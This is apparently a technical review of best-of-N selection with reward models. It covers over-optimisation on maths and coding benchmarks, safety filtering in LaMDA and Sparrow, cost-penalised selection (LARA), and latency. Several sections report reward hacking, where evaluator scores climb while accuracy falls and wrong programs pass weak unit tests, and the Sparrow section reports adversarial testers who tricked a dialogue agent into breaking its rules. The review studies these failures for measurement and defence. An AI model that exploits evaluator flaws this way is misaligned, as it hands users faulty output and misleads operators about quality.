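Schweisthal and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems from three small generators, Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Two reward models, OASST-RM-2.1 (1.4 billion parameters) and Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7 billion), scored the answers, and N ranged from 1 to 256. As an independent measure, they checked whether the final answer matched the answer key.

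With OASST, the average score rose as N increased for all three generators, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single draw to best-of-256.

| Generator | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

The choice of evaluator mattered more than the number of candidates, N. Selecting with Skywork improved every generator's answers, even at N = 256. Selecting with OASST made Qwen's answers worse at every N above 1.

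Schweisthal and colleagues also tested their method for choosing N from logged outcomes. The method used one graded answer to each of 3,973 other problems, and they repeated the test 100 times with different logged answers. For Qwen with OASST, picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy lost 0.8 points on average and gave a harmful N in 73% of runs. Using the lower confidence bound, with a single draw as the default, cut the average loss to 0.2 points and the share of harmful choices to 14%.

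That is still well above the method's 5% target. At N = 256, the estimate effectively rests on about 25 of the 3,973 problems, because few logged answers rank high enough to carry much weight. Confidence intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so in only 75% to 90% of runs. The cautious rule also gives up some of the gain when the evaluator is good. For Gemma with Skywork, it gained 20.6 points, while simply using N = 256 gained 23.7.

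### How often quality falls

Other papers report the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* found it on GSM8K, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-N's accuracy declined after an early peak while its reward kept climbing. However, both papers propose a remedy, which is a reason to look at settings where plain best-of-N fails.

Gui and colleagues give a better idea of how common the problem is. They used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from four generators, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Thirteen reward models scored the answers for all five tasks, giving 65 combinations of model and task. In six of these, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall, and all six were on the programming benchmark MBPP+.

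Some of these failures were large. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, accuracy was lower than with a single draw from N = 2 onwards, and by N = 32 it was lower by 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points respectively. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so a reward model's size alone did not prevent the problem.

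A separate test sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B and scored them with four reward models, on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. When the reward models read both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline up to N = 256. When Tulu-3 8B read only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points. This decline largely disappeared when the researchers masked the question but kept the usual prompt format, so the missing question was probably not the whole cause. A pipeline that formats text differently from the evaluator's training data may therefore select worse answers than the evaluator's published accuracy would suggest.

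These results suggest that over-optimisation is uncommon at values of N that are practical for most products, but can be severe for some combinations of task and evaluator. The results can't be extended to larger N, because a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N reaches the hundreds.

### Relying less on the top score

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, finding the best N means finding a single peak.

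Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for that peak in a sample of outputs with both evaluator scores and true quality. It solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N ln u is negative below a certain score percentile and positive above it. At N = 16, that percentile is the 94th. A slight increase in N makes outputs below it rarer and outputs above it more common, and at the peak the resulting gains and losses in quality cancel out. The drawback is that this method requires the true quality of every output in the sample, rather than one logged outcome per prompt.

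HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. The probability of serving candidate i is

exp(λ r_i) / (exp(λ r_1) + … + exp(λ r_N))

A large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and at λ = 0 the scores have no effect. For the shop's three replies, which scored 2.1, 1.3 and −0.4, soft best-of-N at λ = 1 serves the false 60-day promise 65% of the time, the correct reply 29% and the vague one 5%. This is better than serving the false reply every time, but still far too unreliable to be a safeguard.

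To test the approach, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. They corrupted the scores of the top-scoring summaries so that, within that group, better summaries scored lower. When the corruption affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher expected reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

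A more realistic experiment followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. It used 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts, with a gold reward model as the measure of true quality. The evaluators were small, with 44 million parameters, and some were trained on comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped. Several of them caused over-optimisation. Tuning either N or λ kept quality at its peak, and when an evaluator disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting ignored the evaluator.

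Soft selection has no clear advantage over drawing fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues compared it with a cap on N chosen on half the prompts and tested on the other half. In the six combinations with a faulty top end, both methods gained about 9 points over best-of-32. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft best-of-N with 75 candidate actions for models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Moderate settings helped, but no single setting was best for both outcome measures under every type of error. The paper calls the benefit modest.

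More elaborate methods have not replaced ordinary best-of-N either. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat their theoretically better method on either accuracy or the number of samples needed. A team with enough labelled outcomes to tune a complicated method could probably use them to choose a better N or a better evaluator instead.

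### Redrawing code until it passes the tests

In their study of programs that had to pass unit tests, Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a system should make if wrong programs cause harm.

A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost c points, and serving nothing earned 0. Another attempt at a problem is therefore worthwhile only if the share of passing programs that are correct is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 80% at c = 4 and 89% at c = 8. The actual share falls with further attempts because the remaining problems are mostly hard, so the system should eventually give up.

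Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs for each problem in the HumanEval benchmark from four models in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation treated attempts as free. If wrong programs are harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not identify why.

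Some of the wrong programs had obvious bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another failed on an empty list. The wrong programs that passed also matched the instructions about naming and comments less closely than correct ones did, so users would have received code that was both faulty and harder to read.

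Iyengar later showed that, with N draws, false accepts reduce the share of problems a system solves by at most N times the average false-accept rate. At a rate of 1%, four draws lower the share by at most 4 percentage points, so the evaluator is almost as good as one that never accepts a wrong program. At 100 draws, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the possible loss.

The two analyses also count failures differently. Iyengar treats an unanswered problem and a wrong answer as equally bad, which favours more attempts, whereas Stroebl and colleagues add a penalty for wrong answers, which favours fewer. The second approach suits products with a safe fallback, where withholding a bad output is better than showing it.

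HumanEval and MBPP come with tests written by people, but a coding assistant usually has to write its own. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined this case with 64 candidate programs per problem and prompts that contained a false premise. Increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the system made an avoidable wrong choice on an extended version of HumanEval, and helped only modestly on MBPP. This is probably because a model that accepts the false premise builds it into every test it writes, so more tests repeat the same mistake.

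### User behaviour, delay and changing inputs

Researchers can check whether a mathematics answer or a program is correct, but they can't do this for most product text. The quality of a notification depends partly on whether people open it and whether they still open similar ones after months of receiving them. Gold reward models don't solve this problem, because if the gold model and the evaluator share a fault, such as a preference for confident replies, the fault appears as an improvement in the results. Experiments on fixed prompts also leave out the rest of a conversation, where each reply affects what the user writes next.

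Offline accuracy also doesn't measure waiting time. Best-of-256 needs roughly 256 times as much generation as a single draw, and some users may leave before they see the result. Stroebl and colleagues found a limit of five attempts, which would be lower if each attempt delayed the reply.

Finally, the best N can change after the experiment ends. The guarantee behind the cautious rule of Schweisthal and colleagues assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the logged ones. A new product feature, a news event, a change in users or a new generator can break that assumption. In the GSM8K experiment, replacing Gemma with Qwen while keeping OASST and N = 256 turned a gain of 4.2 points into a loss of 1.5.

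## Human-rated and benchmark tests of safety filtering

The safety of a reply can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers ask people to judge it or use another model in their place. In 2022, Google and DeepMind both published human-rated tests of dialogue systems that screened several candidate replies before showing one. Google's paper on its system, LaMDA, is the fullest early account of a dialogue model with a built-in safety filter.

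### How LaMDA chose a reply

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a family of models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The system uses the filter-then-rank rule. It samples several candidates, drops those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and serves the remaining candidate with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

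Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that human raters would give the reply that label. A sensible reply makes sense in context and doesn't contradict what came before. A specific reply fits this conversation but wouldn't fit most others, so answering a Eurovision fan with "Me too" is sensible but not specific. An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention, or is witty, unexpected or insightful.

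Suppose two replies pass the safety filter. The first has probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three labels and scores 3.35. The second has 0.75, 0.6 and 0.3 and scores 3.15. The first reply ranks higher because sensibleness, the first label, counts three times. Google's researchers chose that weight because it worked well on all their measures. With equal weights, the second reply would have ranked higher, by 1.65 to 1.45.

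Sensibleness alone would be a poor ranking score. A trivial program can reach 70% on it by replying "I don't know" to all questions and "Ok" to everything else. Such replies would also pass most safety filters, so the other two terms are needed to keep bland replies from ranking highest.

### Why scoring was cheap

LaMDA uses one model as both generator and evaluator. Google's researchers taught it to evaluate by training it on examples that each contained a conversation and a reply, followed by an attribute's name and a rating, such as "SENSIBLE" and 1 or "UNSAFE" and 0. Only errors in predicting the rating counted towards the training loss. At serving time, the system adds the attribute's name after a finished reply and reads the probability that the model gives to the desired rating.

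A language model can keep its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so once LaMDA has written a reply, it needs to process only a few more tokens to score it. If the conversation is 500 tokens long and the reply 40, LaMDA might process about ten more tokens to get all four ratings, while a separate evaluator would have to process all 540 before giving its first score. The operator also doesn't need to keep a second model in memory.

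Sharing a model saves work only on scoring, since each extra candidate still takes as much work to generate as the first. It may also make the evaluator's mistakes more like the generator's. A model that doesn't recognise an insult in some dialect could both write it and rate it safe. A team that updates the evaluator would also have to retest the generator, because the two share parameters.

### What the raters found

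To collect safety data, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totalling 48,000 turns. They chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke replies that broke Google's safety objectives, which cover harms such as dangerous suggestions and unfair bias. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against every objective. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of the three found no violation.

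The test set consisted of 1,458 turns from 1,166 adversarial conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. Each version of the model wrote the next reply, and three raters judged it by the same rule. A separate set of 1,477 short dialogues, with five raters per reply, measured quality. The paper's appendix gives these results:

| Version | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
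|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2B | 84.8% | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Pre-trained, 8B | 87.5% | 79.1% | 46.5% | 11.3% |
| Pre-trained, 137B | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| With quality and safety step, 137B | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Full LaMDA, 2B | 93.8% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% |
| Full LaMDA, 8B | 93.5% | 88.0% | 77.4% | 22.2% |
| Full LaMDA, 137B | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

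For the largest model, the quality and safety step cut unsafe replies from 12% to 5.4% (from about 175 to 79 of the 1,458), a difference far too large to be sampling noise. Full LaMDA is also trained to use a search engine, a calculator and a translator. Its unsafe rate was 4.8%, and this further drop is small enough to be chance.

Making the model bigger improved safety much less. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the pre-trained model's safety score by 3.2 points, and the smallest version of full LaMDA was safer than the largest pre-trained model. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because pre-training teaches a model to imitate its source text, which contains both safe and unsafe examples.

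Sensibleness, specificity and interestingness all rose in the same step, so the safety gain also didn't come from serving duller replies. These quality measures matter because a system that refuses everything can score perfectly on safety.

### Several changes at once

The paper's abstract presents filtering candidates with a classifier as a promising way to improve safety, but the step that introduced the filter also changed the generator. Google's researchers used the safety and quality evaluators to screen 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept 800,000 and fine-tuned the generator on them. According to Google Research's summary, *LaMDA* (2022), this was meant to increase the share of high-quality candidates.

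The generator therefore probably wrote fewer unsafe replies even before filtering. The rise from 88.0% to 94.6% combines the effects of better candidates and better selection, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

The baseline further complicates the comparison because the pre-trained model already sampled 16 candidates and served the one with the best score based on its likelihood and length. The new step replaced that score with the quality ranking and added the safety filter. These changes may have had opposing effects on safety. For instance, ranking by interestingness might favour provocative replies, in which case the filter improved safety by more than the overall change suggests.

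Measuring the filter's own effect would require testing at least two more versions of the system, one with the fine-tuned generator and the quality ranking but no safety filter, and one with the original generator, the same ranking and the filter. The first would show how much the filter adds to the fine-tuned generator, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to keep generating extra candidates.

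If the filter caused the whole improvement, it divided the overall odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, from 12:88 to 5.4:94.6. An evaluator that accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones divides the odds by nine on any one prompt. The reduction across all prompts can be smaller if the generator writes almost only unsafe replies to some of them, and adversarial conversations are likely to include such prompts.

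### What a safety score of 95% means

The 4.8% rate of unsafe replies applies to provocative turns, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer, though a determined attacker would see more. If each reply to a provocation had an independent 4.8% chance of being unsafe, five provocations in a row would produce at least one unsafe reply 22% of the time.

The test conversations were also fixed in advance, so nobody could change tactics after seeing how the filter responded. They came from the same collection effort as the training data. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people who attacked LaMDA found common problems rather than rare ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about unusual attacks that could have severe consequences.

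The score gives a mildly offensive joke the same weight as instructions for self-harm, and under the two-out-of-three rule a reply can count as safe even if one rater saw a violation. The raters applied objectives written for American society, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among them. Ratings of single replies also can't capture harm that builds up over time, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Even on this measure, LaMDA scored well below the replies that crowdworkers wrote themselves.

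A safe reply can also be false. The shop assistant's false promise of a 60-day refund would probably pass a filter for hateful or dangerous content, because its tone is polite and harmless. LaMDA handles facts separately, by drafting a reply, searching for evidence and revising the draft. When the researchers had LaMDA play Mount Everest as a teaching aid, about 30% of its replies still contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source.

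The results come from research models. The paper describes its method as "just a recipe" from which teams could build production versions for particular applications. It was published before Google released its chatbot Bard, so it does not show that Bard used the published filter, threshold or ranking formula.

### Sparrow and live attackers

For Sparrow, a research dialogue agent from later in 2022, DeepMind split good behaviour into separate rules written in ordinary language. Raters judged one rule at a time, so a rater who saw a threat could mark the rule against threats as broken instead of giving the whole reply a low grade. These judgements were used to train a rule model, an evaluator that estimates from a rule and the dialogue whether the agent has broken that rule. DeepMind also trained a second kind of evaluator, a preference model, to predict which replies people liked better.

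DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train the generator to write replies that these evaluators scored highly. At serving time, it used the evaluators' scores to rerank several candidate replies and choose one.

DeepMind (2022) reported that participants who tried to trick its agent, Sparrow, into breaking the rules succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often under the same kind of attack. People also judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer, backed by evidence, to 78% of factual questions.

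Sparrow's 8% is not comparable with LaMDA's 4.8% because the two teams used different rules, and Sparrow's testers could read its last reply and try something else. Sparrow's test is therefore closer to how people use a public chatbot.

The threefold difference is between the finished agent and the original model, so it includes the effect of training. The contribution of reranking is the difference in violations between the trained generator with and without it. Comparing the original model with and without reranking shows how well reranking works as a substitute for training.

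One of the two differences could be much larger than the other. Training against an evaluator removes many of the violations it can detect, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it misses. Reranking with the same evaluator would then catch fewer. The same argument applies to LaMDA, whose generator learned from dialogues that its own evaluators had approved. A team that wants selection to add protection after training may do better with an evaluator trained on different data.

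### Putting a price on harm

LaMDA's threshold stops a high quality score from making up for a low safety score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, propose a method called LARA that allows such a trade but calculates the rate of exchange. It uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harm, where a lower cost means a safer reply. The aim is to

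maximise E[r] − β KL, subject to E[c] ≤ τ

E is the average over prompts and served replies, and KL is the divergence from the generator's own outputs. β sets how heavily that divergence counts against the result, and τ is the highest average cost the operator will accept.

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a price. Each candidate gets the score

r − λc

and best-of-N serves the candidate with the highest one. At λ = 0, harm has no effect on the choice. At λ = 2, one extra point of cost cancels two points of helpfulness.

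Suppose a user asks about mixing cleaning products, and the generator writes three replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness r | Cost c | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with a dangerous step | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Useful, with a warning | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The dangerous reply wins when harm is free, the useful one wins at a moderate price, and the refusal wins at a high price.

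Teams often set such a weight by trial and error. LARA calculates it from a calibration set of 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. For any trial value of λ, it weights each reply by exp((r − λc)/β) and computes the average cost under those weights. Raising λ never raises that average, so a binary search finds the lowest λ that meets the limit. If the average meets the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

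Chittepu and colleagues repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set, which took about two minutes, and used a value of λ near the top of the resulting range. This guards against an unlucky sample, but not against users whose requests differ systematically from the calibration prompts.

### The trade-off on Llama and Qwen

The experiments used two small generators, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, with best-of-20. The evaluators were trained on BeaverTails, a public collection of comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The researchers set the cost limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because Llama's average cost was already low. The calibrated λ was 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

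On both generators, average cost and average helpfulness fell as λ rose. Values of λ below the calibrated one broke the limit, while higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. A larger generator, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the paper also shows how the price changes as the limit tightens:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
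| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

A small penalty achieves much of the reduction in harm. Raising λ from 0 to 0.61 lowers the average cost by 0.63, about 60% of the reduction achieved at λ = 17.37, where helpfulness hardly affects the choice of reply. No penalty is large enough to meet a cost limit of −5, because the generator writes too few replies with costs that low. An operator who needs that limit has to change the generator or serve a fallback.

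The right value of λ also depends on the number of candidates, N. Best-of-N stays closer to the generator's usual output when N is small, so Chittepu and colleagues warn that a λ calibrated on 20 replies per prompt would be too harsh with fewer. A team that cuts N to save money has to recalibrate λ.

### An average is a weak safeguard

The constraint applies to average cost, so very safe replies can offset a dangerous one. If 99 replies each have a cost of −4.2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −4.06 and the system meets its limit of −4. Earlier work cited in the paper found that controlling expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. Like any form of best-of-N, LARA can't reject all 20 candidates, so a product that must block particular content still needs a threshold or a separate classifier that can veto replies.

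The limit is also hard to interpret, because the cost model was trained on comparisons and its zero point is arbitrary. People would have to label a sample to find out what rate of harmful replies a value of −4 corresponds to.

### Two judges that disagreed

No people rated the replies in this study. For Llama, the researchers scored answers to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts with two public models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. On these scores, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and safety best among the methods that leave the generator unchanged. With λ = 0, its replies were highly harmful. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness with little gain in safety.

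The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to rate the same qualities from 1 to 10. The calibration made almost no difference to its ratings of best-of-20, which hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.0.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to give similar scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they recommend relying on the two public models instead. The correlation between the two scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the public models. Their explanation is plausible, but the public models come from the research group behind BeaverTails, the source of the selecting evaluators' training data, so these models may share some of the evaluators' errors. Human ratings of a few hundred replies at each λ would help settle which judge was right.

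Both judges found that Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to train a similar limit on harm into the generator, had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety on Llama. Changing that limit requires another training run, whereas LARA needs only a new λ. However, LARA's best-of-20 generates 20 replies to every request.

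## Measured latency and cost

Selection costs money because the system generates candidates that no user will see, and each extra candidate adds to the cost. It also adds latency because the user has to wait until the evaluator has approved a finished answer. Most of this delay occurs even when there is only one candidate.

### Where the extra computation goes

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes the answer one token at a time. All N candidates have the same prompt, so a server that keeps its intermediate results needs to process the prompt only once. Each candidate still needs its own answer tokens and its own scoring pass:

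cost = prompt + N × (answer + scoring)

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and an answer has 200, and the generator costs 1 unit per prompt token and 5 per answer token. One answer costs 2,000 units. Best-of-4 costs 5,000 if the candidates share the prompt and 8,000 if they don't. An evaluator that reads the prompt again with each of the four answers, at 0.1 units per token, adds 480. With sharing, the total is about 2.7 times the cost of a single answer, and this ratio approaches about four as answers get longer relative to the prompt.

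Scoring takes this little compute only if the evaluator reads the text in one pass and outputs a number. Some evaluators write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can take as many tokens as the answer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) timed both kinds on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The tests used a generator with 32 billion parameters, answers of up to 16,000 tokens and a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The one-pass evaluator had 1.5 billion parameters, while the reasoning evaluator was as large as the generator and checked each answer twice.

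| N | Writing the answers | Scoring, small evaluator | Scoring, reasoning evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 s | 0.05 s | 552 s |
| 4 | 288 s | 0.21 s | 657 s |
| 8 | 448 s | 0.42 s | 993 s |
| 32 | 1,434 s | 1.66 s | 3,424 s |
| 128 | 5,514 s | 6.65 s | 13,161 s |

At N = 32, the small evaluator adds 0.1% to the time, while the reasoning evaluator more than triples it.

Generating four answers took only 6% longer than generating one, because a GPU generating a single answer has spare capacity. Beyond eight answers, the time grew almost in proportion to the number of answers, probably because the GPU's memory was full. On a busy server, other users' requests take up some of this spare capacity. A company that pays an AI provider by the token pays for all four answers whether or not the server is busy.

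In image generation, the evaluator can take longer than the generator. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) reports 13 seconds to generate an image and 41 seconds to check it.

### Why a batch waits for its longest answer

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why larger batches can take longer. Some candidates may have to queue if the server is full. Even if all the candidates start at once, the batch isn't finished until the longest one is. Generating more candidates in parallel also makes each token take slightly longer, though this hardly matters when N is small compared with the server's other work.

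If answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, the longest of four answers has about 251 tokens on average, and the longest of 16 has about 288. At 50 tokens per second, the average wait for the longest answer is 5.0 seconds with four answers and 5.8 seconds with 16, compared with 4.0 seconds for a single answer.

Threshold rejection can instead draw candidates one at a time until one passes. If a fraction *a* of candidates passes, this takes 1/*a* attempts on average, which is 1.25 when 80% pass and 2 when half pass. Some requests take much longer than average. When half of candidates pass, one request in 16 still has no accepted answer after four attempts.

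Estimating attempts from the average acceptance rate also underestimates the work. If 90% of candidates pass on half the prompts and 10% pass on the other half, the overall rate is 50%, which suggests two attempts per request. The true average is 5.6, because the hard prompts need ten attempts on average. Limiting attempts reduces the work but sends more users to the fallback.

### A 200-token answer, served directly and as best-of-4

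Suppose the generator processes the prompt once, takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens per second. Scoring takes another 0.1 seconds. The table compares several ways to serve a 200-token answer.

| Method | Tokens generated | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, streamed | 200 | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| One candidate, checked before display | 200 | 4.6 s | 4.6 s |
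| Best-of-4 in parallel, equal lengths | 800 | 4.6 s | 4.6 s |
| Best-of-4 in parallel, longest has 250 tokens | 800 | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Best-of-4, one after another | 800 | 16.6 s | 16.6 s |
| Redraw until accepted, 80% pass | 250 on average | 5.6 s on average | 5.6 s on average |

When the candidates are equally long, best-of-4 quadruples the number of tokens but increases total time by only 2%. The user waits nine times as long for the first token. Checking a single candidate causes the same delay, so a team that already holds back every answer for a check can add parallel candidates with little extra waiting if the server has spare capacity.

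Streaming hides most of the generation time because people read more slowly than the model generates text. A 200-token answer has about 150 words, which take more than half a minute to read. When the answer streams, the user starts reading after 0.5 seconds and doesn't run out of text. With best-of-4, the user starts and finishes about four seconds later.

Going without streaming adds less delay when replies are short. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) measured a chat tool under various loads. The median time until the first characters appeared was between 0.55 and 2.04 seconds with streaming, and between 1.29 and 3.09 without it.

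### How users react to losing streaming

People may also think less of text that appears all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between streaming a new answer and showing a stored one. The median stored answer appeared in full within 0.3 seconds, while the median new one took 4.3 seconds.

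For 265 texts, visitors picked a winner both when the text was streamed and when it was shown at once. These texts won 57% of the votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters also called the same texts superficial or incorrect more often when they were shown at once.

These stored answers arrived almost instantly, often next to one that was still being written. A best-of-N answer appears all at once after a wait, usually alone. A stored answer's thumbs-up rate was 3.0 percentage points lower when it appeared next to a streamed answer, and 1.4 points lower when neither answer on the page streamed. The experiment therefore shows that display affects people's judgement, but it doesn't measure how much a best-of-N product would lose. A team could reveal the approved text gradually and test whether that helps.

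Chen and colleagues used delays caused by congestion in 324,029 conversations on the same site to study the effect of slower streamed answers. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%, but had no detectable effect on votes. A company that only asks people to compare finished answers could therefore miss the harm done by a slow pipeline.

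In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Chen and colleagues kept the streaming speed at 25 tokens per second and varied the time to first token. Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds, and the delay did not change their logged behaviour. However, the participants had assigned tasks to finish, whereas users of a product can leave. Chai, a companion-chatbot company, tested the effect of delay on its own users by deliberately slowing replies.

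None of this matters much for emails and notifications, which a system can write in advance. Nextdoor can also cache its generated subject lines instead of paying to generate them again.

### Dropping weak candidates partway

Best-of-N finishes every candidate, including those that start badly. Speculative rejection, which Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) propose in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, stops the weakest ones early. It starts far more candidates than the GPU could finish. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished texts, and the system drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue, and the system repeats this step whenever memory fills up again. It then serves the finished text with the highest score.

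Stopping low-scoring answers early works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to a prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that scored lower at that point than the eventual winner would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. That cutoff is known only after all the answers are finished, so a real system sometimes drops the answer that would have won.

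With the Llama-3-8B generator and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on one GPU reached scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as an independent judge, also compared each method's answers with best-of-120 answers. After a correction for length, the average win rate across three generators was 70% for speculative rejection and 63% for best-of-3,840.

The savings from speculative rejection matter much less for a product that draws four short answers. The GPU in the experiment could hold 120 candidates in memory at once, so a batch of four would finish before the method dropped any. The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its shorter answers allowed fewer rounds of rejection. Speculative rejection also doesn't restore streaming, because the winning answer is unknown until the end.

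When there is only one candidate, an evaluator that scores partial text can make streaming possible again, because the system can release each piece of text once the evaluator approves it. If the generator writes 50 tokens per second and the evaluator checks every 20 tokens, the system holds text back for about 0.4 seconds plus scoring time. Anthropic's output classifiers also score text as it streams, and the company has measured the overhead. However, users may already have read the harmless beginning of an answer that later turns bad.

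More frequent checks take more compute. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) models the number of rounds of checking as the length of the answer divided by the interval between checks, so halving the interval doubles the number of evaluator calls. Checking a 200-token answer every 20 tokens takes ten calls. If the evaluator starts from the beginning each time, it processes 1,100 answer tokens in total instead of 200. An evaluator that keeps its intermediate results avoids most of that repetition.

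Ordinary reward models are also poorly suited to scoring unfinished text, because developers normally train them on complete answers. Sun and colleagues suggest training the evaluator to predict the final score from a partial answer.

### Adapting the number of candidates to the prompt

A fixed N wastes draws when an early candidate is already good. An adaptive rule draws again only if the expected improvement is worth the cost. Let u be the score percentile of the best candidate so far, from 0 to 1. The expected improvement from one more draw is

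(1 − u)² / 2

If each draw carries a penalty of 0.005 on the same scale, the system should stop once u reaches 0.9. It then needs ten draws on average and serves a candidate that averages the 95th percentile. Best-of-N needs 19 draws to match that average. However, ten sequential 200-token draws take about 40 seconds, while a server with enough capacity could generate all 19 answers in parallel in about six seconds.

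In practice, the system has to estimate the distribution of scores for a new prompt from the candidates drawn so far. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) tested a stopping rule based on such estimates on 200 prompts, with four generators and two reward models. It matched the quality of a fixed N with 15% to 35% fewer generations. Quality meant the reward model's score relative to a high benchmark for each prompt. Because the rule drew candidates one at a time, it saved generations but made the wait longer.

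Jacobson and colleagues limit the wait by allowing at most two batches. The system decides whether to draw the second based on the best score in the first and how long that batch took. A slow first batch suggests that the second will be slow too, so the system accepts a lower score.

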